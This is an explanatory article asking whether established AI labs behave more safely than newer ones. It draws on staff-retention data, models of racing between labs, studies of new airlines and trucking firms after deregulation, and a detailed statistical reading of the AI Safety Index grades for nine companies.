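# Do established AI labs behave more safely than newer ones?

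## The labs being compared and what counts as established or newer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies train such models, and some of them have worked on AI for more than a decade. Google DeepMind dates to 2010, Meta's AI laboratory to 2013 and OpenAI to 2015. The newer companies include xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all started in 2023 and had competitive models within about two years. Whether the older labs behave more safely depends a good deal on how one defines "safely" and "older".

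"Safely" could refer to what a lab promises, what it does, or how much harm its models cause. Safety practice means what a lab does to find and limit harm from its models. The three can differ, since a lab may promise a great deal and do little, and a lab that does little may still cause little harm by luck.

Most of the remaining terms describe steps a careful lab takes around a release. Before the model comes out, staff or outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could give serious help with, for example, weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. A safety framework is the lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Usually the lab responds with stronger safeguards, meaning training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that block those requests or the answers to them, and monitoring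 for misuse. The lab releases the model with a system card (some labs say "model card"), which reports the tests, the limits and the safeguards.

Safeguards of this kind mostly depend on the lab running the model on its own computers. Some labs instead publish open weights, the model's parameters, which anyone can download and run. The lab can then do less about misuse because its filters and monitoring no longer apply, users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Open weights also have benefits, such as allowing outside scrutiny.

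### The nine companies

The comparison covers the nine companies in the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of outside experts grades companies twice a year. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute chose companies based on their April 2026 position on Arena, a public ranking of models, and their continued investment in frontier systems. It also made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one company. DeepSeek had no model in Arena's top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. The nine are therefore not all strictly at the frontier, and the list leaves out some companies with large research staffs, such as Microsoft.

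| Company | Country | Research organisation dates from | Owner or controlling body | Weights | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | 2010 | Alphabet | Gemini closed; smaller Gemma models open | Established |
| Meta | US | 2013 (FAIR) | Meta | Mixed; Llama models open | Established |
| OpenAI | US | 2015 | OpenAI Foundation (control); Microsoft and others hold shares | Main models closed; some smaller ones open | Established |
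| Alibaba Cloud | China | 2017 (DAMO Academy) | Alibaba Group | Mixed; many Qwen models open | Established |
| Z.ai | China | 2019 | Independent, with outside shareholders | Mostly open | Established |
| Anthropic | US | 2021 | Independent; a trust gains the power to choose most of the board | Closed | Newer (disputed) |
| xAI | US | 2023 | SpaceX, since February 2026 | Current models closed; Grok-1 and Grok-2 open | Newer |
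| DeepSeek | China | 2023 | Founder Liang Wenfeng (voting control) | Open | Newer |
| Mistral | France | 2023 | Independent, with outside shareholders | Mixed | Newer |

An established lab is one whose AI research organisation dates from before 2020, and a newer entrant is one founded in 2020 or later. Neither label is a judgement of quality. The classification uses the age of the research organisation, not that of its parent company, a distinction that matters most for xAI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, dates from 2002 and bought xAI in February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*), but xAI still counts as a newer entrant. It was renamed SpaceXAI in July and, after an announcement covered in Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), SpaceXSI in October. Most of the evidence about its safety predates both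 changes, so "xAI" remains the more useful name.

Some of the other dates are also slightly uncertain. Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging the London company DeepMind with Google Brain, a team that started in 2011. The date for Alibaba is that of its general research institute, but a team in its cloud business develops the Qwen models. Neither complication changes whether the company counts as established or newer.

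The 2020 cutoff is harder to defend, because the founding dates from 2010 to 2021 are spaced two or three years apart, with no natural break at 2020. A cutoff at 2018 would make Z.ai a newer entrant, and one at 2022 would make Anthropic an established lab. The only real cluster is the three companies founded in 2023. With nine companies, the choice of cutoff can decide the result, and whether Anthropic counts as established or newer very nearly does.

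Established and newer labs both vary in who owns and controls them. Google DeepMind, Alibaba Cloud and now xAI are part of much larger corporations. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to weigh its stated mission alongside profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake, gains the right to choose a growing share of the board and eventually the majority. xAI took on benefit-corporation status in April 2023 and dropped it in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. Liang Wenfeng kept full voting control of DeepSeek through a 2026 funding round whose investors included the Chinese government, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language reporting.

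### Age and talent

A lab's founding date is a poor guide to the strength of its research staff. Even a month-old company can be strong in the number, experience and retention of its researchers, including those who work on safety.

xAI and Mistral are the obvious examples. Musk started xAI with 11 researchers, several of them from the older labs. The chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, had worked at DeepMind, and Kyle Kosic came from OpenAI, to which he returned a year later. Mistral's three founders were Arthur Mensch, from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Whatever these companies lacked at the start, it was not people who had seen how an established lab trains a large model.

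*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, published by Johnston and Zegart in April 2025, traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's first five major papers and rejected the popular story that inexperienced graduates had produced them. Their update, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. A core of 31 people appears on all seven papers, the same number as a year earlier, which suggests that few of the central staff have left. The median researcher in that core had about 1,200 citations, up from roughly 700.

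Citations are an imperfect measure here because part of the rise came from other researchers citing DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. Still, 700 was more than beginners would typically have. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* reports that the first study found DeepSeek's core team uniformly strong, whereas OpenAI's had a few researchers whose very high citation counts set them apart from the rest.

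A lab can also lose experienced staff within a few years of its founding. In March 2026, when nine of xAI's 11 co-founders had left, Fortune (2026) quoted Musk's admission that the company "was not built right first time around". The last two had reportedly left by the end of the month, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). In November xAI laid off around 60 more people, most of the team behind its image and video generator, according to sources cited in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. So xAI is a newer entrant that began with a strong team but lost these co-founders within three years, while DeepSeek, founded the same year, seems to have kept its core team.

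Staff numbers do not help much in ranking the labs because they mix researchers with everyone else. Google DeepMind had about 6,000 employees in 2025, OpenAI has about 4,500, and xAI had about 1,200. Workers who label training data made up xAI's largest division until the company laid off 500 of them in September 2025.

The best recent figures on researchers specifically come from Zeki Data, a British firm that uses public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports Zeki's findings for four of the nine labs. The retention figures come from an older source, the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), as reported by Fortune (2025), and cover employees hired over the previous two years.

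| Lab | Growth in research and engineering staff, per year | Researchers hired for each one who left | Retention of recent hires (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| Meta | not given | 3 (2025) | 64% |

A lab's hiring ratio depends on how fast it grows as well as how many people leave. If two labs each have 100 researchers and lose ten in a year, their researchers are equally likely to leave. But if one lab doubles in size, it must hire 110 people, for a ratio of 11 to 1, while a lab that grows by a tenth hires 20, for a ratio of 2 to 1. Anthropic and OpenAI grew from a small base, which explains part of their lead over Google DeepMind. Growth does not distort retention in this way. On that measure, Anthropic and DeepMind were almost level in 2025, and the two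 labs with weaker figures were both established ones.

That said, DeepMind has since become less able to keep experienced staff, even though it is three years older. Its hiring ratio was about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. A quarter of the researchers and engineers who left it in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. That August, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers left to form their own startup, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become chairman. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, its protein-structure system, have now left.

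Movement on this scale makes it harder to say what belongs to a lab and what belongs to its people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies as a tightly connected system that hires from the same small pool. Researchers who move take their skills with them, but the knowledge held by a team that has worked together for years stays behind or is lost. Axios also lists interrupted projects among the harms of turnover. The measures above don't capture these effects, and they don't separate safety researchers from everyone else. A lab could therefore do well on every measure while employing hardly anyone to find out what its models might do wrong.

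### Anthropic and Meta

Two companies are hard to classify. Anthropic is the more awkward case because the Index panel gave it the highest grade of the nine. It is a newer entrant by date, but its founders came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, had been vice president of research and Tom Brown had been lead author of the paper on GPT-3, which set the pattern for most later models. Someone who thinks experience makes labs safer would therefore argue that Anthropic was effectively an established lab from its first day.

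If founders' previous employers determine whether a lab counts as established, then xAI and Mistral were also established from their first day, and both received failing grades. A narrower test could distinguish Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI as a group after several had worked on safety there, which was much less true of the other two founding teams. That may well explain the difference in grades, but the explanation rests on what the founders cared about and doesn't support the claim that age or general research experience makes a lab safer. It seems better to classify Anthropic by its founding date, mark the case as disputed, and check whether each finding holds with the company in either group.

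Anthropic now attracts and keeps researchers at least as well as any lab with published figures, but this does not settle the matter either, because some of them may have come for its reputation for safety. In that case, the strength of its staff is partly a result of its safety practice and cannot be the whole cause of it. A source told Axios that Amodei worries new recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission.

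Meta's laboratory, FAIR, by contrast, is the second oldest in the table and was for years among the most productive in the field, yet the panel placed the company sixth in the winter 2025 edition. Meta rose to fourth in summer 2026, with a D+. Its age and research talent were not enough to place it consistently close to Google DeepMind.

Meta's 2025 reorganisation is a weak reason to class it as a newer lab. Its recent frontier work belongs to Meta Superintelligence Labs, which the company set up that year under Alexandr Wang and staffed partly with expensive recruits from rivals, several of whom soon left. But Google also reorganised its AI research, in 2023, and Google DeepMind isn't usually considered a newcomer as a result. The new unit also doesn't explain Meta's low grades, since they began in 2024, before it existed, and Meta climbed to fourth place after it was set up.

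## Why an experienced lab with many researchers might be safer, or might not

If older labs are safer, the cause must be something that tends to come with age, such as spare staff, practice in testing, a business worth protecting, or researchers with enough standing to object. Each of these could also make no difference or even do harm, and each would affect labs' behavior differently.

### What size and experience could add

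The simplest argument that larger labs are safer is that they have more staff to spare. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes skilled people away from improving it, which is easier for a company with thousands of employees than for one with a few hundred. If this is right, larger labs will run more evaluations, and any lab will run more as it grows. But managers can assign spare staff to products instead. Evidence against the argument would include a large lab that tests no more than a small one, or a safety team that stays the same size while the rest of the company doubles.

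Experience can make a lab safer because a team that has tested several models knows which tests gave false reassurance and how long the work takes. Testing should improve from one release to the next within the same lab, whatever its founding date. xAI and Mistral, whose founders came from older labs, should also have tested well from the start. If they didn't, either the founders didn't bring the knowledge with them or a lack of knowledge was never the problem. The second explanation is quite plausible, because established labs publish many of their methods and a newcomer can copy them without repeating the mistakes that led to them. Any advantage from experience should then shrink within a few years, and a lab that still tests little after three years is probably doing so by choice.

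A lab with many paying customers also has more to lose from a scandal. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) reviews theoretical work suggesting that a firm close to bankruptcy may choose low safety because its shareholders won't bear the cost of a crash if the firm fails anyway. An AI company with little revenue is in a somewhat similar position. But a large enough catastrophe could do more damage than even the richest lab is worth, and then no lab's shareholders would bear the full cost.

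Evidence from airlines suggests that the fear of losing customers is a fairly weak restraint on unsafe behavior. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviews a study by Borenstein and Zimmerman of fatal US airline accidents between 1962 and 1985. The airline's shares fell by an average of about 1.5 percent in the first two trading days after a crash with passengers on board. After the 13 accidents that followed deregulation, the airline lost bookings over four months equal to 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, though this estimate was at best marginally statistically significant. Few safety failures are as visible as a fatal crash, and most harm from an AI model would be harder to trace to its maker.

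If reputation restrains labs, customers should leave after a serious incident and the lab should then change its practice. But revenue also discourages caution, because a month's delay costs more when more customers are waiting. The informative cases are those where acting on a safety concern would have delayed a profitable product.

Researchers who worry about risk can object, and senior ones are expensive to replace, so managers have some reason to listen. Evidence that a lab postponed or changed a release after an internal objection would support this argument, while evidence that managers overruled or fired objectors, or that objectors resigned, would count against it. Growth may weaken the effect if product teams expand faster than safety teams, because objectors then make up a smaller share of staff even as their number grows. New labs can also have senior researchers who worry about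 risk, as Anthropic did among its founders.

### Racing from in front and from behind

Labs also react to each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several firms race to build a transformative AI system. Each firm picks a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins. A lower level improves its odds of finishing first, so every firm has a reason to cut safety, and each cut encourages the others to follow. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the same spiral in spending on safety, security and evaluating a system's effects.

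Whether a firm is ahead or behind matters more in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). It models two profit-maximising firms that choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, both race. When it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium. One equilibrium is then for the leader to race to a chosen distance beyond what safety research has reached and pause, while the follower always races. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

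This fits the common idea that newcomers hurry while leaders can be careful. But the model sorts firms by position, so an established lab that has fallen behind should race like any other follower. The model also assumes that the danger depends only on the leading firm's capability, so a follower's haste does no harm until it catches up. In practice, a lab a few months behind can still release an AI system with poor safeguards. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

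*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that otherwise responsible developers might cut corners for fear that a rival will turn a lead into a decisive advantage. The leading lab has the most to lose from being overtaken, so if it has a close rival, it may behave no more safely than a follower.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models identical labs, which do not differ in age or position, and they still race. In the main calibration, three competing labs pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would extend it to 69 months. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. The more relevant result is that when another lab joins, every lab requires a larger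 cut in risk before it will accept another month of delay. The arrival of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral could therefore have made the older labs less careful too, and a comparison of old and new labs today would miss that effect.

There is a little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A Safe move advanced a player one step. An Unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The regressions cover 338 people. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices.

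In analysis the researchers label exploratory, players copied their opponents. An opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 80 to 90 percent in the full models. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, but the estimate was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. When a player's own last move had been Unsafe, a lead if anything raised the odds of another. Winners also tended to have chosen Unsafe more often than losers, as one would expect when Unsafe moves are faster. This is a reason to doubt that leaders will be careful, since some may have got ahead by choosing speed over safety.

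A newcomer could instead compete on safety by testing thoroughly from its first release and winning customers partly for that reason. Anthropic is the obvious candidate among the nine labs, but one case can't show that newcomers in general could do this. The strategy also requires customers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Rose points out that air passengers find this difficult, and it is hardly easier for someone choosing between two chatbots.

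### New airlines and trucking companies

The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978 and its trucking industry in 1980, and many new companies entered both. This let researchers test whether newcomers were less safe. Kanafani and Keeler (1989) compared 20 established airlines with 25 new ones over 1982–85, using maintenance spending, inspection results, near collisions and accidents. They could not show that the new airlines had a worse record, and found weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance. Later work was less reassuring. It includes *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report to Congress by its audit office, the GAO, that defined a new airline as one with five or fewer years of operation.

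| Study | Years | Measure | Established airlines | New airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanafani and Keeler | 1982–85 | All accidents | – | No significant difference |
| Evans | 1971–87 | All accidents, other things equal | – | About half the established rate |
| Barnett and Higgins | 1979–86 | Passenger's risk of death per flight | 1 in 11.8 million | 1 in 870,000 |
| Oster and Zorn | 1979–85 | Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.22 | 0.90 |
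| GAO | 1990–94 | All accidents per million departures | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Savage | 1991–95 | Accidents and lesser incidents per million departures | 50.5 | 75.9 |

The studies of the 1980s disagree mainly because they count different things. New airlines looked no worse than established ones on accidents of all kinds but much worse on deaths, and those deaths came from very few companies. In Barnett and Higgins's sample, only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal crash, and each had one.

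It was also hard to classify airlines as new or established. Some studies counted World Airlines, which had two accidents and a very high accident rate, as new, although it had flown charters for years. Kanafani and Keeler classed Southwest as new and Pacific Southwest as established, even though both had previously flown within a single state. It is similarly hard to decide whether Anthropic is a new lab or an established one.

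GAO studied 262 airlines, but its accident rate for new airlines rests on only 13 accidents, and 69 of the 79 new airlines had none. It had far more data on incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident, and the incident rate was 52 percent higher for new airlines. Among new airlines with large aircraft, the incident rate more than tripled between the first and second years, which is odd if inexperience was the cause. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airline safety regulator, told GAO that they did not know why new airlines did worse, but guessed that fleets had grown faster than the companies could train staff and maintain aircraft.

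If that guess is right, the danger is fast growth, which can happen at old companies too. Anthropic's research staff has grown faster than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, so it would be the most exposed of the three. That does not fit its top place in the expert ratings.

Profitability may matter as well as age. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and tested whether one year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, predicted accidents in the next. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was followed by an accident rate about 7 percent lower. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it unlikely that the link exists only because good managers produce both profit and safety. The link was clearest among the smaller airlines and absent among the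 largest, perhaps because the FAA watched the largest more closely. Airlines with more experience, measured in miles flown, had fewer fatal accidents and far fewer reported incidents, but experience had no clear effect on total accidents.

A later study by Madsen at Brigham Young University covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were least likely when an airline's finances were either much better or much worse than in its recent past. They were more likely at airlines close to their profit targets, so healthy finances do not guarantee that a company will be careful.

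The phrase "safety learning curve" comes from trucking. Corsi and Fanara (1988) used federal reviews of for-hire trucking companies from September 1986 to April 1988 and grouped the companies by when they were licensed. *Background to New Entrant Safety Fitness Assurance Process* (2000), by the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US transport department, gives the results. Companies licensed before July 1980 had 0.55 crashes per million vehicle miles, those licensed from then until the end of 1984 had 0.62, and the newest had 0.81. Only 17 percent of the newest had a driver safety training programme, about half the share among the others.

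Attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. A 1995 study found that crash rates fell with company age, but it found no link between age and compliance with safety rules. The researchers later discovered errors in their crash analysis. A 1998 study found no steady decline in crashes with age, but far fewer rule violations at older companies. In 2000 the Volpe Center tried a broader scoring system, which rated 48 percent of new companies deficient on accidents, compared with 24 percent of experienced ones. *The impact of new entrants and the new entrant program* (Cantor, Corsi and Grimm, 2017) also found that more experienced companies had significantly better safety performance.

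On balance, new trucking companies seem to have been less safe, but the crash figures can't establish a "learning curve." Corsi and Fanara compared companies of different ages at one time rather than following the same companies as they aged. If dangerous companies tend to go out of business, the survivors will look safer even if no company learned anything. The same problem affects comparisons of AI labs, because the established labs are the ones that lasted.

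Other differences weaken the analogy further. Regulators had a fixed definition of an accident and could calculate accidents per departure or per mile, whereas AI has no agreed definition of an incident and no measure of exposure. There are also only nine labs to compare, while there were hundreds of airlines and more than 400,000 trucking companies. Even among 262 airlines, the new ones had only 13 accidents. Airlines also worked under common rules. A new airline needed safety approval before its first flight, and the FAA then inspected new airlines with large aircraft about three times as often as established ones, which may have hidden part of the danger of inexperience.

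AI labs operate under different governments with different rules. In the United States, the closest thing to a common standard is the White House accord of September 2026. According to Gan, it commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Mistral and the three Chinese labs are not part of it.

New airlines also flew mostly the same aircraft as older airlines, on routes where others had already learned what goes wrong. By contrast, every frontier lab, old or new, releases systems that nobody has operated before, so some of what an established lab learned from its earlier models may no longer apply.

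## Expert safety ratings and how much nine scores can show

AI labs have no accident record like the airlines', so the nearest substitute is expert judgement. Of the best-known ratings, only the AI Safety Index covers all nine labs. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has scored the safety frameworks of five of them. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that one researcher maintained until September 2025, covered six.

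### From 37 indicators to one score

For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models, and grouped them into six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests a company has run on its main models. Current Harms (nine) covers results on public safety benchmarks, the strength of safeguards and the company's record of incidents. Safety Frameworks (four) covers published policies, and Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling systems far more capable than today's. Governance and Accountability (four) covers legal structure and the treatment of staff who raise concerns. Information Sharing (ten) covers what a company publishes about its models and how it deals with lawmakers. The Index thus adds together promises, practice and harm, even though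 a lab can do well on one and badly on another.

The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so the scores don't reflect anything a lab did after that. They drew on company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey they emailed to the companies in April. Seven outside reviewers then received the evidence as a set of grading sheets. Most are professors, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each reviewer graded only the domains close to their expertise. The grading standard is absolute, so in principle all nine labs could earn an A.

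An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F, and a plus or minus moves the value by 0.3. A company's domain score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Indicators have no fixed weights within a domain, so reviewers decide which matter most. If they weighted the indicators equally, each one in a four-indicator domain would count two and a half times as much toward the overall score as each of the ten in Information Sharing.

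The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed about a company or calculate a margin of error for its score. Without that margin, readers can't tell whether a gap as small as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud reflects a real difference.

### The scores and what changed

| Lab | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
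|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | No |

The best grade is a C+, so the panel considers even the leading lab far from adequate. The letters also exaggerate some small differences. On the scorecard of the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score had slipped by only 0.03, to just below the boundary at 2.3. (The text of the full report still gives it a C+.)

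Meta was the only lab whose score went up. It gained 0.22 points and rose from sixth place to fourth. The reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework, more testing and a greater willingness to engage with severe risks. xAI lost 0.52 points and dropped from fourth to seventh. These moves look dramatic partly because only 0.19 points had separated fourth place from eighth in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition.

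Most of xAI's 0.52-point fall came from domains other than Current Harms. The reviewers did hold the Grok scandal against xAI, in which people used its chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. But xAI already had an F in Current Harms in winter 2025. An F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, and each domain is a sixth of the total, so a worse mark there can account for at most 0.12 points of the fall. The larger drops in its grades were from C to D in Information Sharing and from D to F in Governance and Accountability.

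xAI had also stopped answering the survey, for the first time since the Index began. Some of its fall may therefore reflect silence and not worse behaviour, though the reviewers had substantive complaints too. According to the Future of Life Institute, they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and found "gaping holes" in its testing, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

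DeepSeek's scores are even less stable. The Future of Life Institute gave it 0.37 in summer 2025, 1.02 that winter and 0.47 the following summer. When a company discloses very little, its score probably depends heavily on how reviewers treat the gaps. That is a more likely explanation for these swings than equally large changes in DeepSeek's safety practices within a year.

The measure also changed slightly between the last two editions. The institute added two indicators to Current Harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use, and the panel gained a member. The military indicator mattered most for Anthropic, whose work with the Pentagon several reviewers singled out in their comments. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, treats this as a central contradiction in the ranking. The contradiction is weaker if the grade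 is an average over six domains, since a lab can have the highest average and still have a serious fault. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that the panel was judging changes of policy, which do not show that military use by itself makes a model unsafe.

### Where the order is solid

The domain grades show which parts of the ranking depend on the decision to weight all six domains equally.

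| Lab | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
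| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored higher than all six other labs in every domain, so they would be the top three however the domains were weighted. Two of them are established labs, and the classification of the third is disputed.

Lower in the ranking, the order varies by domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score above Meta on Current Harms, where Meta ties with DeepSeek, which is ten years younger. xAI scores above both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on Risk Assessment, the domain closest to safety practice as opposed to promises. So although every established lab has a higher overall score than xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, that pattern does not hold in every domain.

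The grades also show little about differences on tests that hardly any company runs. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had carried out human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm, on the models under review. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. One reviewer objected to companies promoting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

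### Do older labs score higher?

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if the oldest lab has the highest score, the second-oldest has the second-highest and so on, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and close to 0 if age and score are unrelated. It is calculated from the squared differences between each lab's rank by age and its rank by score. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral share the last three places by age, so each receives the average rank of 8.

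| Lab | Rank by age | Rank by score | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| xAI | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 40. The standard formula for nine items gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 40) / (9 × 80), or 0.67, and allowing for the three-way tie lowers this to 0.66. Older labs therefore tend to score higher, but the correlation falls a little short of the roughly 0.70 needed to pass a conventional significance test with only nine labs. Such a test is a rough guide at best here, because the nine companies are not a random sample from a larger population of labs.

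A better way to judge the figure is to see how much it moves when one changes something that ought not to matter much.

| Labs included | Edition | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | Summer 2026 | 0.66 |
| All nine, with Anthropic dated from OpenAI's founding in 2015 | Summer 2026 | 0.83 |
| Without Anthropic | Summer 2026 | 0.88 |
| Without xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | Summer 2026 | −0.09 |
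| Without Mistral | Summer 2026 | 0.54 |
| The same eight labs | Winter 2025 | 0.11 |

Anthropic alone contributes 25 of the 40 points of disagreement. The correlation is very strong without it, and nearly as strong if Anthropic is given OpenAI's age on the argument that it inherited OpenAI's experience. Anyone who wants to claim that established labs are safer therefore has a motive to exclude Anthropic or change its age, and needs a reason for doing so that doesn't depend on its score.

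Removing the three labs founded in 2023 has the opposite effect, leaving practically no relationship between age and score among the other six. The result for all nine therefore comes from the low scores of those three labs. If each additional year of experience made a lab a little safer, scores should rise with age among the older six. They don't, but six labs are too few to rule out such an effect, and Anthropic again has a large influence on the result.

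The most troubling problem is that the correlation for the same eight labs rose from 0.11 to 0.54 between editions, in about seven months, even though their order by age did not change. All of that rise comes from Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI changing places in the lower part of the table, where the winter scores had been nearly equal. Someone who did this calculation in December 2025 would have concluded that age hardly mattered.

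### Which group Anthropic belongs to

Ranks treat a gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 0.69. Comparing group averages avoids this weakness, but the result depends even more on how Anthropic is classified. Without the two older Chinese labs, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic average 2.07, compared with 0.48 for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Moving Anthropic to the second group changes the averages to 1.87 and 1.03 and reduces the gap from 1.58 to 0.84.

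| Labs compared | Gap if Anthropic counts as established | Gap if Anthropic counts as newer |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026, without Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Summer 2026, all nine | 1.19 | 0.44 |
| Winter 2025, all eight | 0.62 | −0.10 |

Comparing all nine labs is fairer because it includes two established labs that the other comparison leaves out. With Anthropic counted as a newer lab, the gap shrinks to 0.44 points, which is less than the 0.55 points DeepSeek lost between two editions. In winter 2025, under the same classification, the newer labs scored slightly higher.

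A single high score can shift an average of three or four companies considerably, but it has less effect on comparisons between pairs of labs. In summer 2026, the five established labs outscored the three founded in 2023 in all 15 pairs, though all five scored below Anthropic. In winter 2025, when the 2023 group included only xAI and DeepSeek, the established labs scored higher in just six of ten pairs. The latest evidence fits the claim that established labs do better than the 2023 companies very well, but it comes from only one edition.

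### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI's results differ from the Index's because SaferAI rated only companies' safety frameworks, ignoring system cards and research papers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion its framework never mentions and 100 percent on one it meets to the highest standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk.

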